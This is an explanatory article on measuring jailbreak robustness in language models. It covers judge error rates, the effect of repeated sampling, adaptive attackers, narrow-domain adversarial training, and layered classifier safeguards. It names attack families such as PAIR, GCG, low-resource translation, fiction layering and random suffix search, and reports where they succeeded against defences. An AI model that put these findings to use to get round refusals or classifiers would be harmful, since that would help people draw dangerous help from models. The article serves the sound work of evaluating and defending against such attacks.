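A test on held-out attacks gives a lower limit on what the best attacker could achieve, but no upper limit. Suppose one in 1,000 attacks of some kind works on a model. A test of 80 such attacks, chosen at random, has a 92% chance of finding none that work. An attacker who tries 3,000 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer tries.

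Tests also differ in how far the attack can respond to the defence:

| Attack in the test | What the attacker can change | What a zero ASR would support |
|---|---|---|
| Stored prompts | Nothing | The model refuses these prompts and probably close relatives |
| Standard algorithm, such as GCG or PAIR, aimed at the trained model | The prompt | This algorithm fails with these settings and this much computing |
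| Adaptive attacker | The prompt and the method | People who tried hard to break this particular defence failed |

### Six judges on the same responses

Every attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the judge. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini under eight attacks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built JailMeter-Eva for *JailMeter* and left out explicit refusals because they are easy for most judges to classify.

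HarmBench's judge is a fine-tuned classifier. The other five judges each use a prompted general-purpose model, and Mu used the same model for all five. JailbreakBench's judge gives a single verdict. StrongREJECT's judge checks for a refusal, then scores how specific and convincing the answer is. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

JADES agreed most often with the human labels on both sets, with 92.3% accuracy on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT came second and HarmBench third. The table gives the errors of three judges on JailMeter-Eva, calculated from Mu's percentages. According to the human labels, 73 of the 330 responses were successful jailbreaks, a true ASR of 22.1%.

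| Judge | Successes recognised, of 73 | Failures marked as successes, of 257 | ASR the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 67 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 65 | 15 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 55 | 30 | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench's accuracy was 85.5%, only 7.6 points above the 77.9% that a judge would score by labelling every response a failure. Its reported attack success rate is still fairly close to the true rate, because the 18 successes it labelled as failures partly cancel the 30 failures it labelled as successes.

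JADES and JailbreakQR come from the same team, so JADES's first place on JailMeter-Eva, a rival team's dataset, is more convincing than its result on JailbreakQR. Huang and colleagues reported 97.27% accuracy for their own judge on JailMeter-Eva, but it did worse than JADES there when Mu ran both on the same model. JailMeter-Eva counts an attack as successful only if the answer is complete, whereas Mu also counted partial successes in JailbreakQR.

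Judges can disagree far more about a single attack family. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and tested them on three models. The ASR was 96.0% when they judged responses by searching for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a fine-tuned classifier and 2.7% when Qwen3 30B applied StrongREJECT's instructions. They checked 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was always the strictest. For an attack that uses layers of fiction, the ASR was 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with Qwen3.

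### How a judge's errors change a low ASR

If the true ASR is $\theta$, a judge reports on average

$$p = q_1\,\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

where $q_1$ is the share of real successes it recognises and $q_0$ is the share of failures it recognises. The table applies the error rates from JailMeter-Eva to four true ASRs.

| True ASR | JADES reports | StrongREJECT reports | JailbreakBench reports |
|---|---|---|---|
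| 0% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 11.7% |
| 2% | 5.6% | 7.5% | 12.9% |
| 4% | 7.4% | 9.2% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 21.5% | 22.5% | 24.4% |

When the true ASR is low, most of the reported successes are false positives. If a defence halved the true ASR from 4% to 2%, the reported ASR would fall by only about a quarter with JADES and about a tenth with JailbreakBench. False positives may be rarer in a real test, where most responses are plain refusals. But on JailbreakQR, which includes refusals, JADES's false positive rate was no lower, at 5.8%.

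*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, a 2026 paper on correcting such errors, uses a standard estimate that solves the equation for $\theta$:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With JADES's error rates, a measured ASR of 5% becomes 1.3% after correction. A measured 3% becomes −1.0%, which is impossible and suggests that the judge's false positive rate was lower in this test than on JailMeter-Eva. The correction depends on accurate error rates, so developers should estimate them from human labels on the trained model's own responses.

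A judge's false negatives make a model look safer than it is. Suppose four of 80 attacks succeed. A judge that recognises 75% of successes would almost never miss all four, but one that recognises 20% would miss them all 41% of the time. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes such a failure in agents that carry out transactions. The judge found no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula can't correct a reported rate of zero, because its estimate is then zero or negative whatever the true rate is.

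Judges may do worse still on responses that attacks have distorted. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human ratings of 6,642 responses from four models under five attacks. Four common judges did only slightly better than chance on a balanced selection of these. However, people rated only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That judge had therefore misclassified every failed attack in the sample, which makes these cases unusually hard for other judges. This probably explains much of the gap between these results and Mu's.

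People rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) harmful. In one comparison, an attack that samples thousands of responses had the highest attack success rate (ASR) before a correction for false positives and the lowest after it. Nobody labelled the unflagged responses, so this correction can lower an ASR but never raise it. The study included no adversarially trained models. Circuit breakers can make a model produce garbled text, which may be harder to judge.

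### One response or many

Because a chat model's responses vary, ASR also depends on how many the tester draws. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

At $p = 1\%$, this is about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400.

Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect without any jailbreak by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at an ordinary randomness setting. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one response the judge counted as harmful.

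| Judge | One response | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 with StrongREJECT's instructions | 0% | 50% |

Judge errors accumulate over repeated responses, just as real successes do. With 100 responses per request, a false positive rate of 0.7% would produce the 50% figure even if every response were safe. An informal check by hand put the true figure at about 42%, so most of these successes seem to be real. The single-response test therefore missed failures on roughly 21 of the 50 requests.

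Some researchers make the test stricter by counting an attack as successful only if it works repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the attack success rate (ASR) can fall sharply when a prompt must work every time in as many as ten evaluations. A prompt that works half the time would succeed ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time. The stricter test measures how reliably an attack works, so a low ASR doesn't rule out that the attack can sometimes succeed.

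The number of attempts can change which attack looks strongest. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that repeated rewriting beat the fiction attack by 64% to 32%. When they allowed each attack up to five responses, the fiction attack did better, by 66% to 16%. That change also reduced the number of separate searches for rewriting. They recommend plotting attack success rate against the number of attempts and giving plain requests as many attempts as attacked ones.

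### Attackers who respond to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, including some trained on known attacks, against attackers who adapted to each defence. Most of the defences failed, despite the low attack success rates originally reported for them.

One explanation for the weakness of the trained defences comes from work on image recognition. A network trained on a fixed set of attacks, or on weak ones, learns to resist those attacks and little else. Image classifiers have gained meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimised against the network throughout training, and only against the kinds of change to the image that were used in that training.

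By this distinction, fine-tuning a low-rank adapter on WildJailbreak or SafeEdit is the weaker kind of training. R2D2, continuous adversarial training (CAT) and latent adversarial training (LAT) are the stronger kind, because they all optimise attacks as the model changes. But none of these three was among the 12 defences, so the study doesn't show whether they would have resisted attacks better.

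Nasr and colleagues argue that in a good evaluation, the evaluators try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail. They recommend that developers attack their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to attack them by hand too. They warn against aiming to beat any particular automated attack, since the resulting defence can end up stopping only that attack.

### Does forbidding only one subject help?

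A developer might hope to train a model to robustly refuse requests about one dangerous subject, even if it can't train robust refusal of everything harmful. Wang and colleagues tested this in their narrow-domain study, where the only forbidden behaviour was helping someone make a bomb. Human judges counted a response as a failure only if it gave accurate, specific help well beyond an encyclopaedia's description. Wang and colleagues avoided an automated judge because a developer could use the same judge as a filter and guarantee a perfect score.

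The attack data for the three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo came from 3,725 stored HarmBench attacks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the original model and for each version, labelled by its share of attack data.

| Test | Original | 11% attacks | 15% attacks | 16% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored jailbreaks | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Requests written by hand | 100% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
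| Random search for a suffix | 100% | 97% | 51% | 0% |

Every version failed on at least one of the tests in the last two rows. The first two rows alone would have suggested that the problem was solved. Wang and colleagues point out that PAIR's prompts resemble the stored attacks in the training data, so the good result on PAIR is unsurprising. The figures for handwritten requests come from only ten responses per model, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

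The study forbade only one subject, but its training data covered HarmBench's full range of harmful subjects. The experiment doesn't rule out that training on thousands of varied attacks on that one subject would work better.

Each of five existing classifiers also failed to stop at least one kind of attack without refusing more than 5% of ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues' own classifier, which reads the whole conversation and reasons through a checklist, passed every test except the one on stored jailbreaks. They conclude that safety training, adversarial training and classifiers can't fully prevent even this one narrow kind of misuse.

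### Training as one of several safeguards

Wang et al. and Nasr et al. mainly asked whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort it takes. Imperfect training can still be worthwhile if it raises that effort. An attacker needs ten attempts on average if an attack works 10% of the time, but 1,000 if it works 0.1% of the time, which gives the company many more chances to notice and suspend the attacker's account. Much of this benefit disappears if one person finds a reliable prompt and shares it, so the company also needs to respond quickly.

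Training can also work alongside a classifier. If 5% of attacks get past the model's refusals and a classifier misses 5% of attacks, only 0.25% get past both, assuming the errors are independent. If the classifier tends to miss the same attacks that the model fails to refuse, the combined figure could be as high as 5%.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this kind of combination for GPT-6 Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers, some of which read the model's internal activations, and with later detection of misuse. It also applies stricter refusals to accounts that seem high-risk. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other safeguards would still need to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI didn't say whether the training had included these jailbreaks.

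OpenAI also retests each jailbreak from earlier rounds and runs a rapid-response team around the clock. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that new automated attackers tested the finished model. A developer needs to retest old jailbreaks to check that known weaknesses have stayed fixed, and to run new attackers to look for unknown ones. Peng and colleagues' work on rapid response suggests that updates can block close variants of a new attack after only a few examples.

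According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the company's classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. In a public bug bounty, people found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a system that uses a fortieth of the compute of a baseline classifier that reads the whole exchange. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack drew answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. This result is stronger evidence of robustness than a low ASR on stored prompts, because the testers were trying to break this particular system. But the search was limited, and an attack that worked on only some of the eight questions would not have counted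 as universal.

Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. For Claude Fable 5.1, it chose a wider safety margin on cybersecurity and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless uses. When it released the model, it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

A company can combine safeguards in this way only while it runs the model itself. Once it releases the weights, any remaining protection must come from the training.
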